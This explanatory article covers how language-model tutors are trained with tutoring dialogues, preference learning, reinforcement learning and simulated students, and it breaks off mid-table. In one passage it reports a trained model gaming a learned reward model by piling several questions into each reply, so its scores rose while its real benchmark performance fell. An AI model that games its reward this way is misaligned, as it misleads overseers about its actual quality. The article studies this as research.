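# Training language models to teach with simulated students and learning-gain rewards

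## Why language models answer instead of teaching

Language-model tutoring is the use of a large language model to teach a person through conversation. Developers release most of these models as assistants, trained to answer whatever the user asks. A tutor, however, should leave the student able to do the work alone, and researchers have recently begun to train models specifically for that job. Typically, the tutor model talks with a simulated student, which is a second model standing in for a learner. The tutor model's reward depends on the learning gain, which is how much better the student solves problems after the conversation than before it.

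Suppose a student solving 3(x + 4) = 18 writes 3x + 4 = 18 and gets x = 14/3. One tutor replies, "You forgot to multiply the 4 by 3. The equation becomes 3x + 12 = 18, so x = 2." Another replies, "Put 14/3 back into the original equation. What does the left side come to?"

After the first reply, the student has the right answer but may not have learned the rule. Given 5(x − 2) = 20, the student may well write 5x − 2 = 20 next. After the second reply, the student knows only that the left side comes to 26, but has learned a check that works on any equation. A student who then notices that the 4 was not multiplied has corrected the mistake without being told. Whether the second reply succeeds depends on the next few turns, because a student who never understood what the bracket means could stare at 26 for a long time, and the tutor would then have to give more away.

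### Training that favours the answer

General-purpose assistants often make the first kind of reply even in the role of tutor. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them with a simulated student on mathematics problems and used another model to judge whether the tutor gave the solution away, which is called answer leakage. GPT-4o leaked in 35% of conversations, DeepSeek V3 in 47% and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct in 61%. These models are now old, so the exact rates matter less than the accompanying rise of 33 to 39 percentage points in the student's success rate on the tutored problem. The two models that leaked most also produced the two largest rises, so they would rank as the best tutors if judged only by the student's score. They are also stronger at mathematics than the small models in the comparison, so leakage may not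 fully explain the larger rises.

Language models answer instead of teaching partly because of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) describes that text as heavily skewed towards a question-in, answer-out format. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024), the report on Google's LearnLM tutor, adds that high-quality teaching is effectively missing from it. This is plausible, because answer keys and forum threads give the solution but rarely show how a student reached it.

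Pre-training can't fully explain why models answer instead of teaching, because a model that has only been pre-trained doesn't behave like an assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida and a law on internet gambling. The short, direct answers that users know come from later training.

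The best-known form of that later training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the assistant is trained to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn conversation, singles out OpenAI's InstructGPT as an early success. People usually compare single replies. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) point out that annotators see the conversation so far and rank candidates for the next turn, so they can't easily judge a question whose value depends on the user's answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi suspect that annotators therefore favour complete but presumptuous answers.

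That is a conjecture, as they acknowledge. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) provides firmer support, reporting that preference datasets of the time explicitly marked asking questions as the worse choice. Most models in the study also took fewer steps to establish shared understanding than people do.

Zhang and colleagues then changed the preference labels. For ambiguous factual questions, simulated users replied to the model's clarifying question, the model answered, and the label depended on whether that answer matched what each user had meant. Ties went to the direct answer. Across three base models, training on these labels improved F1 (a measure of overlap between the given and expected answers) by 4 to 5% over training on ordinary next-turn labels. This modest gain came largely from judging the model's response one exchange later.

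*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary RLHF rewards each reply given the conversation so far, while the user cares about how well the whole conversation serves their goal. High rewards for individual replies don't guarantee a good conversation, so *CollabLLM* scores each reply by the average value of the whole conversation across simulated continuations. On difficult mathematics problems, its best version of Llama-3.1-8B reached 16.5% accuracy, against 11.0% for the original model and 12.5% for the original model with a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions.

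Looking further ahead makes a model a better collaborator, but it solves perhaps half of the problem for teaching. In the mathematics task, $R^*$ rewards a correct final solution in the conversation, along with brevity and interactivity, so a model that works the whole problem itself still gets the full reward for correctness. Training a teacher requires a reward that depends on what the student can do.

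Asking more questions isn't a reliable sign of teaching either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports a run that trained on whole conversations with a learned reward model as the only training signal. Performance on a separate benchmark, MindEval, rose and then fell while the reward model's scores kept rising. The trained model achieved those high scores partly by asking several questions in one reply.

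Users also put some pressure on models to give answers. Jurenka and colleagues observe that social norms let a human tutor lead a student through questions, whereas learners feel free to demand the answer from a machine or walk away. In *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025), learners' satisfaction with hints correlated with answer leakage at 0.22. That correlation is weak (about 5% of the variance), and some participants found hints that leaked the answer frustrating. Still, training a tutor on satisfaction ratings would push it slightly toward giving answers away.

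### How much help, and what it leaves behind

Educational researchers knew of this trade-off long before chatbots, and in 2007 Koedinger and Aleven named it the assistance dilemma. Giving students information saves time and helps them answer accurately, but past some point the tutor has done the work and the student learns nothing. Withholding information makes students produce their own solutions and draw on what they already know, though they flounder if too much is withheld. Nobody has a general formula for how much help to give or when. Later work, still preliminary, tended to favour a middle level of help, such as alternating worked examples with problems.

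The timing of feedback also involves a tradeoff. A tutor that flags every slip immediately helps students correct their errors quickly but takes away the chance to see where an error leads. Asking the student to put 14/3 back into the equation lets them see this.

Teachers usually handle the dilemma with scaffolding. This is temporary help, such as a hint or a guiding question, that lets students do work they could not yet do alone. Support fading means withdrawing that help as students become able to work independently. A tutor that never stops giving hints does not do this, even if its hints are excellent.

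Why should it matter who writes the line 3x + 12 = 18? The account that tutoring researchers most often borrow is ICAP, which Chi and Wylie (2014), in *The ICAP Framework*, built on what students visibly do:

- *Passive* students take in material and do nothing else with it, as when the algebra student reads the tutor's correction.
- *Active* students handle the material without adding to it. Copying out the corrected steps counts, and so does underlining.
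- *Constructive* students produce something that goes beyond what they received, such as a reason why the 3 must multiply both terms.
- *Interactive* students do this in dialogue, for example by defending a step to a partner who questions it.

The ICAP hypothesis is that learning increases as engagement moves from passive to active to constructive to interactive. A student who "explains" a step by repeating the text word for word is only active, not constructive, because the explanation adds nothing new. Similarly, if a student says "so I multiply both by 3" right after a tutor model has said exactly that, the reply is poor evidence that the student understands.

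Chi and Wylie also admit that visible behaviour is an imperfect proxy for mental engagement, since someone who listens in silence may be thinking hard. Interactive engagement, the top of the scale, is difficult even for human teachers to bring about. Chi (2018) reports on a five-year project that taught ICAP to schoolteachers, who had trouble designing interactive activities and getting students to engage in them.

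ICAP predicts learning, but "learning" can refer to quite different results. The weakest is immediate success, where the student solves 3(x + 4) = 18 after the conversation, perhaps with the tutor's words still in view. Near transfer is success on a new problem with the same solution structure, such as 5(x − 2) = 20. Delayed retention is being able to do it some weeks later, without the conversation at hand. The telling reply at the start of this section guarantees immediate success, at least for a student who can copy, but near transfer and delayed retention are much less certain.

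To measure any of these, an experimenter gives the student a post-test, a set of problems to attempt alone after tutoring, and compares the result with the student's earlier performance. A student who goes from solving 40% of such problems to 70% has a learning gain of 30 percentage points. The meaning of this gain depends on the test. If the post-test repeats the tutored problem, the student may score higher only because the tutor said "x = 2".

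In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) coded 88 studies of language-model tutoring. Of these, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching in some form, but only 34 measured any later outcome for the learner or the task. There was even less evidence on stronger outcomes such as transfer and delayed retention.

### The tools for changing a model's behaviour

Every training method in this field adjusts the same thing. A language model with weights $\theta$ gives a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a whole reply is the product of these:

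$$p_\theta(u_t \mid u_{<t}) = \prod_n p_\theta(u_{t,n} \mid u_{t,<n},\, u_{<t})$$

Here $u_t$ is the reply at turn $t$, $u_{t,n}$ is its $n$-th token, and $u_{<t}$ is the conversation before it. Training makes some replies more probable and others less, and the methods differ in what they use to judge a reply.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses examples to define a good reply. Developers collect conversations that show the behaviour they want, then train the model to raise the probability of each tutor reply, token by token. For the algebra student, someone would write the reply about putting 14/3 back into the equation, and the model would be trained to produce it at that point in the conversation. Jurenka and colleagues note that the trend has been towards fewer but better demonstrations. The drawback is that the model trains on conversations it didn't take part in, so it doesn't learn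 from how students respond to its own replies.

Preference training starts from pairs: two replies to the same conversation, one chosen and one rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. For a context $x$, a chosen reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

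where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy from before training, $\sigma$ the logistic function (which squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1), and $\beta$ a setting that controls how far the model may drift from the copy. The loss falls when the chosen reply gains probability relative to the rejected one.

Which reply is "chosen" depends on who is choosing. Someone who wants the homework finished picks "x = 2", while a mathematics teacher probably picks the substitution. DPO, as usually applied, also has the single-turn problem. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) explains that practitioners commonly treat all earlier turns as fixed context and optimise only the last reply. In use, the model then has to continue conversations that contain its own earlier replies, which differ from those in its training data.

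Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model by scoring the results of what it tries. The model is treated as a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Here, the situation is the conversation so far, and the action is the next reply. A *rollout* is one complete conversation with the simulated student, and the *reward* is a number that scores it. Training raises the probability of the actions in well-rewarded rollouts. In on-policy RL, each new batch of rollouts comes from the current version of the model, so the model learns from mistakes it actually makes. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used this approach for TutorRL, which rewards a tutor once, at the end of the conversation.

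A reward needs something to compare it with. If the student solves 60% of the test questions afterwards, that could reflect fine tutoring on a hard problem or poor tutoring on an easy one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) deals with this by running several rollouts from the same problem and grading them against one another. The *advantage* of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

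where $r_i$ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. TutorRL uses eight conversations per problem. Say one earns 0.9, six earn 0.5 and one earns 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.2, so the advantages are +2, zero for the six in the middle, and −2. Training makes everything the tutor wrote in the best conversation more likely and everything it wrote in the worst less likely. It skips the student's words.

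GRPO assigns credit crudely. A clumsy question in a successful conversation gets the same credit as the question that helped the student, and a group in which all eight conversations earn the same reward contributes nothing to the update. GRPO also rewards a high score regardless of how the tutor achieved it. If the tutor announced the solution in the conversation that scored 0.9, the tutor model will announce solutions more often.

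### Before language models

Earlier teaching machines did not have this problem because people wrote all their content. Jurenka and colleagues trace these machines from the mechanical devices of Pressey (1924) and Skinner (1954), through early computer-assisted instruction, to intelligent tutoring systems, most of which were rule-based. These systems led students through set material, gave feedback on steps or solutions, and often chose the next problem based on how the student did on the last ones. AutoTutor could hold a tutoring conversation, but Adak and colleagues note that its builders had to write all the pedagogy, domain knowledge and feedback by hand. Jurenka and colleagues cite an estimate that an hour of tutoring content for systems of this type took 200 to 300 hours to develop.

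Meta-analyses of these systems often found moderate to large effects on average, but some studies found large effects and others almost none. Critics complained that the systems, which predate language models, gave students too much help through hints and scaffolds and so failed to develop deep understanding.

Some researchers tried to learn the teaching policy from data instead of writing it by hand. They used reinforcement learning to choose between a few actions, such as telling the student the next step or asking for it, and showing a worked example or setting a problem. Because there were so few actions and the description of the student was coarse, they could estimate from records of past sessions which action tended to work best. A person still had to write the tutor's sentences.

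Language models removed that labour. A developer can now get a fluent tutor from a single prompt, though Jurenka and colleagues see prompting as similar to the old expert systems, since both depend on someone spelling out good teaching in advance. The alternative is training, which is still less common. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 15 optimised a model specifically for tutoring. In those that use reinforcement learning, the tutor no longer chooses from a fixed menu of actions. It can give any reply that the model could write, which always includes the complete solution.

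## Training on tutoring dialogues and pedagogical instructions

Fine-tuning a language model on conversations in which a teacher withholds the solution is a direct way to make it less likely to give solutions away. Good conversations of this kind are hard to get because recording real lessons raises privacy problems and untrained people acting as tutors tend to teach badly. Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2023), in *MATHDIAL*, also found the existing public collections too small, too noisy or too low in teaching quality. Researchers have therefore used language models to play the student, the teacher or both.

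### Making the dialogues

For MathDial, human teachers tutored a simulated student on grade-school word problems. To give the student a believable mistake, the researchers sampled 50 solutions to each problem from ChatGPT, grouped the wrong ones by final answer and kept the most common. InstructGPT then played a student who had made that mistake. Its prompt included one of six profiles of common difficulties in algebra, such as failing to recognise the type of problem.

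The 91 teachers saw the correct solution beside the student's attempt. Before writing each reply, they had to choose a kind of move. *Focus* directs the student to the next step ("So what should you do next?"), while *probing* makes the student examine an idea ("Why do you think you need to add these numbers?"). *Telling* reveals a strategy or an answer, and *generic* covers greetings and small talk.

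The dataset contains 2,861 conversations. Teachers used telling less than any other move, but they used it more as conversations went on and students got stuck. The teachers reported that they cleared up the confusion in about 89% of conversations, and in 14% they did so by revealing most of the answer. The dataset therefore includes teachers' decisions about when to reveal the answer, which a simple rule against revealing it would leave out.

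*ConvoLearn* (Sharma, Pea and Subramonyam, 2026) also paired teachers with a simulated student, in middle-school earth science. The 323 certified teachers talked with "Jamie", a student played by Gemini 1.5 Pro. Jamie opened with a question, such as what the best evidence is that the continents have moved. Each teacher studied two of 21 teaching techniques, passed a quiz on them and used them in six 20-turn conversations. The researchers logged keystrokes and dropped conversations with too few key presses for the length of the text, a sign that a chatbot had written it. The final dataset has 2,134 conversations.

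A simulated student limits what even a good teacher can demonstrate. Some ConvoLearn teachers had to connect the science to the student's cultural background, but Jamie, the simulated student, didn't have one. Dialogues with this task make up only 9% of the data.

Language models playing a dean, a teacher and a student generated SocraticLM's 35,000 dialogues, each of which ends when the student gives the correct solution and the tutor acknowledges it (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026, *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*). The dataset is about twelve times the size of MathDial. TutorChat is larger still, with 80,000 synthetic conversations about textbook chapters, though its purpose is closer to explaining a text accurately than to withholding a solution.

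*CoDAE* (Yuan, LaCroix and colleagues, 2025) starts from real conversations between students and a GPT-4 tutor on a homework platform. Many students wrote only "ok" or "i don't know", and the tutor answered every "i don't know" with the next step of the solution, so a student could get the whole solution by repeating it. The researchers used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to rewrite the tutor's replies as guidance that does not reveal the answer, which gave 2,901 samples, over half of them in economics. They then added messages that demand the answer, plead ignorance or threaten the tutor, each with a human-written reply.

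This covers the moments when a tutor is most likely to give in. But no student responded to the rewritten guidance, so we can't tell from the data whether it would have helped.

### What models gain by imitating tutors

Small models fine-tuned on MathDial learned to give students room to explore a problem. Three experts rated 50 replies from each of several tutors. They judged 89% of replies correct for the fine-tuned Flan-T5, which has 780 million parameters, and 43% for the 2023 version of ChatGPT. On a three-point scale for how much room the tutor left the student to explore, Flan-T5 scored 2.19, ChatGPT 1.43 and the human teachers 2.42.

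Macina and colleagues also let the tutors hold whole conversations with the simulated student. They counted how often the student reached the right answer and how often the tutor stated it first.

| Tutor | Student succeeds within 5 turns | Tutor tells within 5 turns | Student succeeds within 10 turns | Tutor tells within 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "What is the next step?" | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
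| ChatGPT | 29% | 16% | 53% | 32% |
| Fine-tuned Flan-T5 | 30% | under 1% | 39% | 4% |
| Human teachers (original conversations) | 59% | under 1% | 82% | 4% |

After five turns, the fine-tuned Flan-T5 looks clearly better than ChatGPT, because its students succeed as often and it almost never tells them the answer. After ten turns, it still rarely tells them, but its students succeed less often than ChatGPT's. Some of ChatGPT's lead may come from students who only repeated an answer they had just heard, since the definition of success doesn't exclude them. If every student whom ChatGPT told the answer went on to repeat it, only 21% of its students succeeded without being told, compared with at least 35% of Flan-T5's. The published percentages aren't enough to determine which tutor had more students succeed without being told.

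The other rows show that a quarter of the simulated students recovered when the tutor only repeated a question, so the first 25 percentage points of a tutor's success rate may have little to do with its skill. The human teachers revealed answers no more often than Flan-T5 did, yet their students succeeded about twice as often. Flan-T5 had learned to reveal answers rarely, as teachers do, but had not learned most of what teachers do instead.

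Fine-tuning on MathDial also carried over poorly to unfamiliar problems. About 60% of the test problems had appeared in the training conversations. Flan-T5 scored 11.3 on those problems and 6.9 on new ones, using BLEU, which measures word overlap with the teacher's actual reply. BLEU is a poor measure of teaching, since two good hints may share no words, but the drop suggests that the model had partly learned what teachers say about particular problems.

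The ConvoLearn results are harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the 1,250 best conversations and asked 31 other teachers to rate short dialogues on a five-point scale. The model averaged 3.49, which was statistically indistinguishable from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 3.56 and below Gemini 2.0 Flash's 3.82. That is respectable for a 7-billion-parameter model, but the teachers didn't rate the original Mistral-7B, so their ratings don't measure the effect of the training. The two larger models also received little more than the name of the technique and a short task instruction, and a fuller prompt might have changed the ranking.

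Yuan and colleagues report that four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters became more helpful as teachers and gave away answers less readily after training on CoDAE. Another language model scored them, and the test questions came from held-out portions of the same datasets. This is reasonable evidence that the models learned the behaviour in the examples, including how to refuse a pushy student, but not evidence about whether students learn from them.

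A reply can resemble good tutoring and still miss the student's mistake. Petukhova and colleagues found this in SocraticLM, a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the 35,000 synthetic dialogues. They used GPT-5 as a judge and first set aside the replies with factual errors, which were about half. When asked whether each remaining reply identified the student's mistake, GPT-5 gave a clear "yes" for less than 5%. When asked whether the reply left the student with something to do, it gave a "yes" for 65%. SocraticLM often asked general questions about the problem that were unrelated to the error. A question such as "What are we trying to find?" does little to help a student who has turned 3(x + 4) into 3x + 4.

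Part of this may come from the age and size of the underlying model, which also had to work without the correct solution. Still, it fits what Sharma and colleagues say about their own method, that imitation teaches the surface form of teacher talk but not when or why a given move is appropriate. They have good reason to say so, because supervised fine-tuning treats a question the student badly needed the same as one the teacher asked out of habit.

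### Correcting the imitation with contrasts

Preference training can make some of these distinctions explicit. Petukhova and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on MathDial, the SocraticLM dialogues, and replies that GPT-5 wrote to both correct and incorrect solutions. They included correct solutions so that the model wouldn't assume every student had made a mistake. They then had GPT-4.1 spoil one quality at a time in GPT-5's replies to incorrect solutions, for example by getting a fact wrong, missing the mistake or revealing the final answer. The good and spoiled replies formed 29,390 pairs for DPO.

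GPT-5 judged only 13.7% of the original model's replies to be factually sound, counting wrong numbers and invented details about the student's work as errors. Fine-tuning on the dialogues raised this to 46.3%. The rate was 59.7% for a version that also received the correct solution and a flag for whether the student was right. DPO on the spoiled pairs then raised it only slightly, to 60.1%.

The model still often miscopied numbers from the problem or the student's work, so the researchers made another 20,000 pairs in which the rejected reply had altered numbers. The figure rose to 70.1%. DPO helped here because the researchers had identified a specific error and built pairs to target it. With a different base model, GPT-4.1-nano, DPO lowered factual accuracy from 84.4% to 66.7%.

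The preference training impressed people less than the factuality scores would suggest. Ten annotators, all language-technology students or professors, made 105 comparisons, with ties allowed. They chose the fine-tuned model over the original 67.6% of the time, but the final DPO version over the fine-tuned one only 35.3% of the time. They also chose the DPO version over GPT-5 in 54.3% of cases, mostly because GPT-5 revealed the answer. However, GPT-5 rated 96.2% of its own replies factually sound, so the 8-billion-parameter tutor is still much more likely than GPT-5 to tell the student something false, even though it is better at withholding the answer.

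### Learning the student's lines by mistake

A model trained on tutoring dialogues can learn from the student's turns when it should learn from the tutor's. In *Student Data Paradox and Curious Case of Single Student-Tutor Model*, Sonkar, Liu and Baraniuk (2024) trained versions of Vicuna, an open model, on 648 biology conversations full of student misconceptions. One version learned to predict the student's turns, and another learned to predict the tutor's.

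After training to imitate students, the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 53.2% to 40.6% on ARC, a set of school science questions that require reasoning. It also fell from 32.9% to 23.8% on the single-answer form of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The version trained to imitate tutors scored 52.1% and 34.6%, close to the original on both. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the original model scored 60.8%, the tutor version 61.0%, and the student version 55.4%. The 13-billion-parameter models followed the same pattern.

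The large losses came from training on the student's half of the dialogue, so Adak and colleagues' survey is too broad in summarising this result as harm from training on student–tutor dialogue. Imitating the tutor may also do some harm. When the 7-billion-parameter tutor version wrote its own answers to TruthfulQA, their BLEU overlap with the reference answers fell from 49.7 to 42.7, although some of that drop could be a change of phrasing.

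The losses probably came from the student version learning to answer as someone who is often wrong, rather than from forgetting its biology. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, barely moved (51.0% to 50.8%). Consistent with this explanation, the ARC score partly recovered, to 45.5%, when Sonkar and colleagues put a marker before and after every student line so that the model could associate the errors with the markers.

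A simpler remedy when training a tutor is to compute the loss only on the tutor's words, while the model still reads the whole conversation as context. Yuan and colleagues did this after their models sometimes wrote the student's message instead of a reply to it, and MathDial and ConvoLearn also train on teacher turns alone. This remedy doesn't help when training a realistic simulated student, because that model has to learn the student's mistakes.

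### Why LearnLM doesn't define good teaching

Each of these datasets reflects a view of how a tutor should behave, and a model trained on one of them applies that view in every conversation. Google trained its first LearnLM tutor in a similar way, fine-tuning it on a mixture of human-written and synthetic examples. For the second version, described in *LearnLM*, Modi, Veerubhotla and colleagues (2024) no longer tried to teach the model a single style.

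Their reasons came from schools, education companies and Google's product teams, and from more than 20 follow-up interviews. Good tutoring varied with age, subject, culture and product, so behaviour that suited one setting could be wrong in another. These groups most wanted a model that would follow a teacher's or developer's instructions even when a student tried to get round them. Fine-tuning a separate model for each product was also expensive, and each one became outdated whenever a better base model appeared.

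Modi and colleagues therefore trained for *pedagogical instruction following*, which means obeying written instructions about how to teach. These instructions go into the system prompt, the text that a developer places before the conversation and that takes priority over what the user asks. In the notation used earlier, the model now learns

$$p_\theta(u_t \mid s,\, u_{<t})$$

where $s$ is the system instruction. The same conversation can call for different replies under different instructions. If a teacher has written "make students check their own answers", the student with x = 14/3 should hear the suggestion to put it back into the equation. If the teacher prefers worked examples after a mistake, the tutor should work through a similar equation first.

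Each conversation in the demonstration data starts with its own instruction, which describes the specific teaching behaviour that follows. A generic instruction such as "be a good tutor" does not help the model predict the next reply, so the model learns to ignore it.

The preference data came from raters who compared the model's replies by how well they followed the instruction. The researchers used these judgements to train a reward model for RLHF. They report that demonstrations helped somewhat and that reinforcement learning helped considerably more. They suggest that preferences capture subtle differences in how a model interprets an instruction over a long conversation.

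Google mixed all this material into Gemini's ordinary training, at the fine-tuning, reward-model and reinforcement-learning stages, rather than adding it afterwards. Examples of a tutor refusing to answer would ordinarily conflict with examples of an assistant answering, but here the instruction distinguishes the two cases, so the model can learn both and is less likely to lose its other abilities.

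### One instruction and what it requires

One test scenario is set in an introductory programming course. A student has written a Python program that counts vowels, consonants and capital letters, but it gives the wrong counts for "Am I a better coder than Steve Jobs?" The student pastes in the code, asks "Why doesn't this work?" and wants a quick fix.

The system instruction tells the model to keep its replies brief and encouraging and to guide the student without giving the answer or the code. It adds, "You must be very careful to NOT help the student cheat", and twice threatens to fire the tutor. The student's program counts everything except lowercase vowels as consonants, including spaces and the question mark. A reply that follows the instruction might be, "What does your program do with the space after 'Am'?" Giving corrected code would break the instruction, although it would be more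 useful to a working programmer.

In another scenario, a university student is preparing for a debate on nationalism, and the tutor's instructions are to open with a short overview of the topic and follow the student's requests. A tutor trained to always explain first, or never to, would fail either the programmer or this student.

### How experts rated LearnLM

Google tested LearnLM on 49 scenarios of this kind. Experienced tutors played the learners and talked first with one model and then with another, without knowing which was which. Both models got the same instruction. About three other experts then read each pair of conversations and rated which tutor they preferred on a seven-point scale.

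The readers preferred LearnLM over GPT-4o by 31%, over Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11% and over Gemini 1.5 Pro by 13%. These figures are average strengths of preference, not the share of comparisons that LearnLM won. The companies have since replaced all of these models, so only the comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is still of interest. LearnLM was built on that model, so the 13% reflects a real but moderate gain from adding the teaching data.

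The experts who had played the learners were less convinced. They preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o but had no substantial preference between LearnLM and either Claude or Gemini. In their comments, those who preferred LearnLM were more likely to mention that it kept them on topic, challenged them or didn't just give the answer. Others found it patronising, or thought it withheld the answer when the student clearly needed it.

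Holding back may simply seem better to someone reading a conversation than to someone taking part in it. Neither group can say whether holding back works, because the learners were experts playing a role and took no post-test. Modi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well ratings on their teaching criteria translate into learning.

### Study modes and the limits of instruction

The large AI companies have since added optional teaching modes to their assistants. In April 2025, Anthropic introduced a learning mode for Claude that responds with guiding questions. OpenAI launched study mode in ChatGPT that July and said it ran on custom system instructions written with teachers and other experts. OpenAI acknowledged that this would make the behaviour somewhat inconsistent, and said it planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. Google followed in August with Guided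 Learning, which runs on Gemini models. Google had been adding LearnLM's data to Gemini since version 2.0, so Guided Learning probably relies on both training and instructions.

There is a strong case for letting instructions determine whether and how a model teaches. Someone who wants a program fixed shouldn't have to sit through a tutorial, and a teacher who wants worked examples should be able to get them from a model that would otherwise ask questions. A teacher can also change the tutor's behaviour by editing a paragraph of instructions, while changing a fine-tuned model takes new data and more training.

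The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to tell the model to teach. A student who opens a chat without that instruction gets the usual assistant, and one who can switch study mode off can get the answer a moment later. LearnLM's training does not try to change this, because it deliberately ties teaching behaviour to instructions. All 49 test scenarios included such an instruction, so the expert ratings do not show how the model treats a struggling student without one, or whether it has acquired any disposition to teach.

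Relying on instructions also gives some of the work back to the teacher. Jurenka and colleagues' comparison of prompting with the old expert systems still holds, since a model that follows instructions better depends just as much on what the teacher writes. An instruction such as "guide the student without giving the answer" is easy to write, but SocraticLM's general questions would satisfy it. The teacher can't list every mistake that students will make, so the tutor still has to recognise that this student failed to multiply the 4 by 3 and find a question that reveals the mistake.

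A developer could combine the methods by training the model in an educational product to diagnose mistakes and offer hints by default, while letting a teacher's instructions override that behavior. This seems better for a classroom, because students would still get a reasonable tutor, rather than a model that just gives answers, when the teacher's instructions are short or careless. It would be a worse default for a general assistant, because most of its users haven't asked to be taught.

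## Building a simulated student and checking that it behaves like one

To train a tutor model by reinforcement learning, developers need something that can answer many thousands of its questions, including the bad ones it asks early in training. Real students are too few and too slow for this. Of the 88 tutoring studies that Adak and colleagues coded for their survey, 14 used simulated students. They warn that training with an easily exploited simulator can reward a tutor for the wrong thing without anyone noticing.

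A useful simulated student has to make the mistakes that real students make and change its answers for the same reasons they do. Developers can check the mistakes against records of real answers. Checking the response to teaching is much harder, because a record shows only how a student responded to the hint they got, not how they would have responded to a different one.

### Four constructions

The simplest simulated student is a weaker language model whose weights stay frozen while the tutor trains. The developer picks problems that this model often gets wrong and lets it make its own mistakes. These mistakes are genuine in that the model can't reliably solve the problems alone, so a tutor that gets it to the right answer has probably helped. But a small language model's mistakes may differ from a child's.

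*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, was given the profiles of 15 English learners and asked to write essays with each learner's typical errors. It scored 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well its errors matched the learners'. The far stronger GPT-5.4 scored 0.514, so the weaker model did not match the learners' errors any better.

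A common alternative is to tell a strong model to act as a learner, as MathDial and ConvoLearn did. The prompt may include a wrong answer, a typical difficulty or a personality. This takes almost no work to set up, and the resulting student can talk about anything.

A predictor of correct answers doesn't talk at all. It uses knowledge tracing, which estimates from a student's past answers how likely the next one is to be right. The classic form, Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, keeps a probability $P(L)$ that the student has mastered a skill. It also has a probability $s$ of slipping on a mastered skill and a probability $g$ of guessing correctly without mastery:

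$$P(\text{correct}) = P(L)(1-s) + (1-P(L))\,g$$

With $P(L) = 0.4$, $s = 0.1$ and $g = 0.2$, the student has a 48% chance of answering correctly. A correct answer raises the estimate of mastery to 0.36/0.48 = 0.75, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.04/0.52, or about 0.08. A fourth parameter, the chance that the student learned from the attempt, then raises the estimate.

Developers can easily fit this model to data and check its forecasts. However, its only input is a list of right and wrong answers, so the forecast would be the same whether or not the tutor had explained the bracket well. Newer versions also take the dialogue as input, and some developers use these versions' forecasts to reward tutors.

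The remaining option is to fine-tune a language model on what real learners wrote, mistakes included. Getting enough data about any one person is difficult. In the collection of English learners' essays that Yang and colleagues used, the median learner had written three.

### The competence paradox

A strong model told to act as a weak student has to respond as if it could not solve problems that it can solve. Yang and colleagues call this the competence paradox, citing work by Zhihao Yuan and colleagues (2026). Adding "You do not know how to expand brackets" to the prompt does not remove what the model learned about brackets from its weights, and its training as an assistant favours correct and helpful replies. The simulated student may therefore solve problems that are supposed to be too hard for it.

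The simulated student can also be too weak, failing problems that the real student would have solved. A prompt that describes someone as "weak at algebra" doesn't specify which equations they can solve.

Martynova and colleagues (2025) collected the views of teachers who had tutored simulated students. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, the teachers found these students too attentive, emotionally flat, too sophisticated in their language and inconsistent from turn to turn. The attentiveness is probably the most serious problem for training, because a simulated student that reads every word of a long hint will make long hints look effective, while a real twelve-year-old may stop after the first line.

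### Comparing simulated replies with real ones

Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, measured how far such simulators are from real students. They used 2,000 online chats from the learning platform Eedi, in which trained human tutors helped middle-school students with multiple-choice mathematics questions. At each turn, the simulator read the real conversation so far and wrote the student's next message. The researchers compared it with the real message in six respects:

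- the kind of move, such as giving a mathematical answer, asking for information or going off topic
- whether the answer was right
- whether the simulator made the same error, in cases where the student was wrong
- how far the message changed a knowledge-tracing model's estimate of the student's mastery
- wording, for which they used one measure of similar meaning and one of shared words (ROUGE-L)
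- how probable the tutor's real next message would be after the simulated one

They tested several prompts and small Llama models fine-tuned on the real students' messages. They further trained some of the fine-tuned models with DPO, using pairs of candidate replies ranked by average score on these measures. One prompted model, the "oracle", got a summary of how the student behaved in the conversation it was simulating.

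| Simulated student | Same kind of move | Same correctness | Same error | Shared words (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, simple prompt | 50.0% | 59.3% | 2.2% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5 mini, with reasoning | 57.6% | 58.7% | 0.9% | 0.22 |
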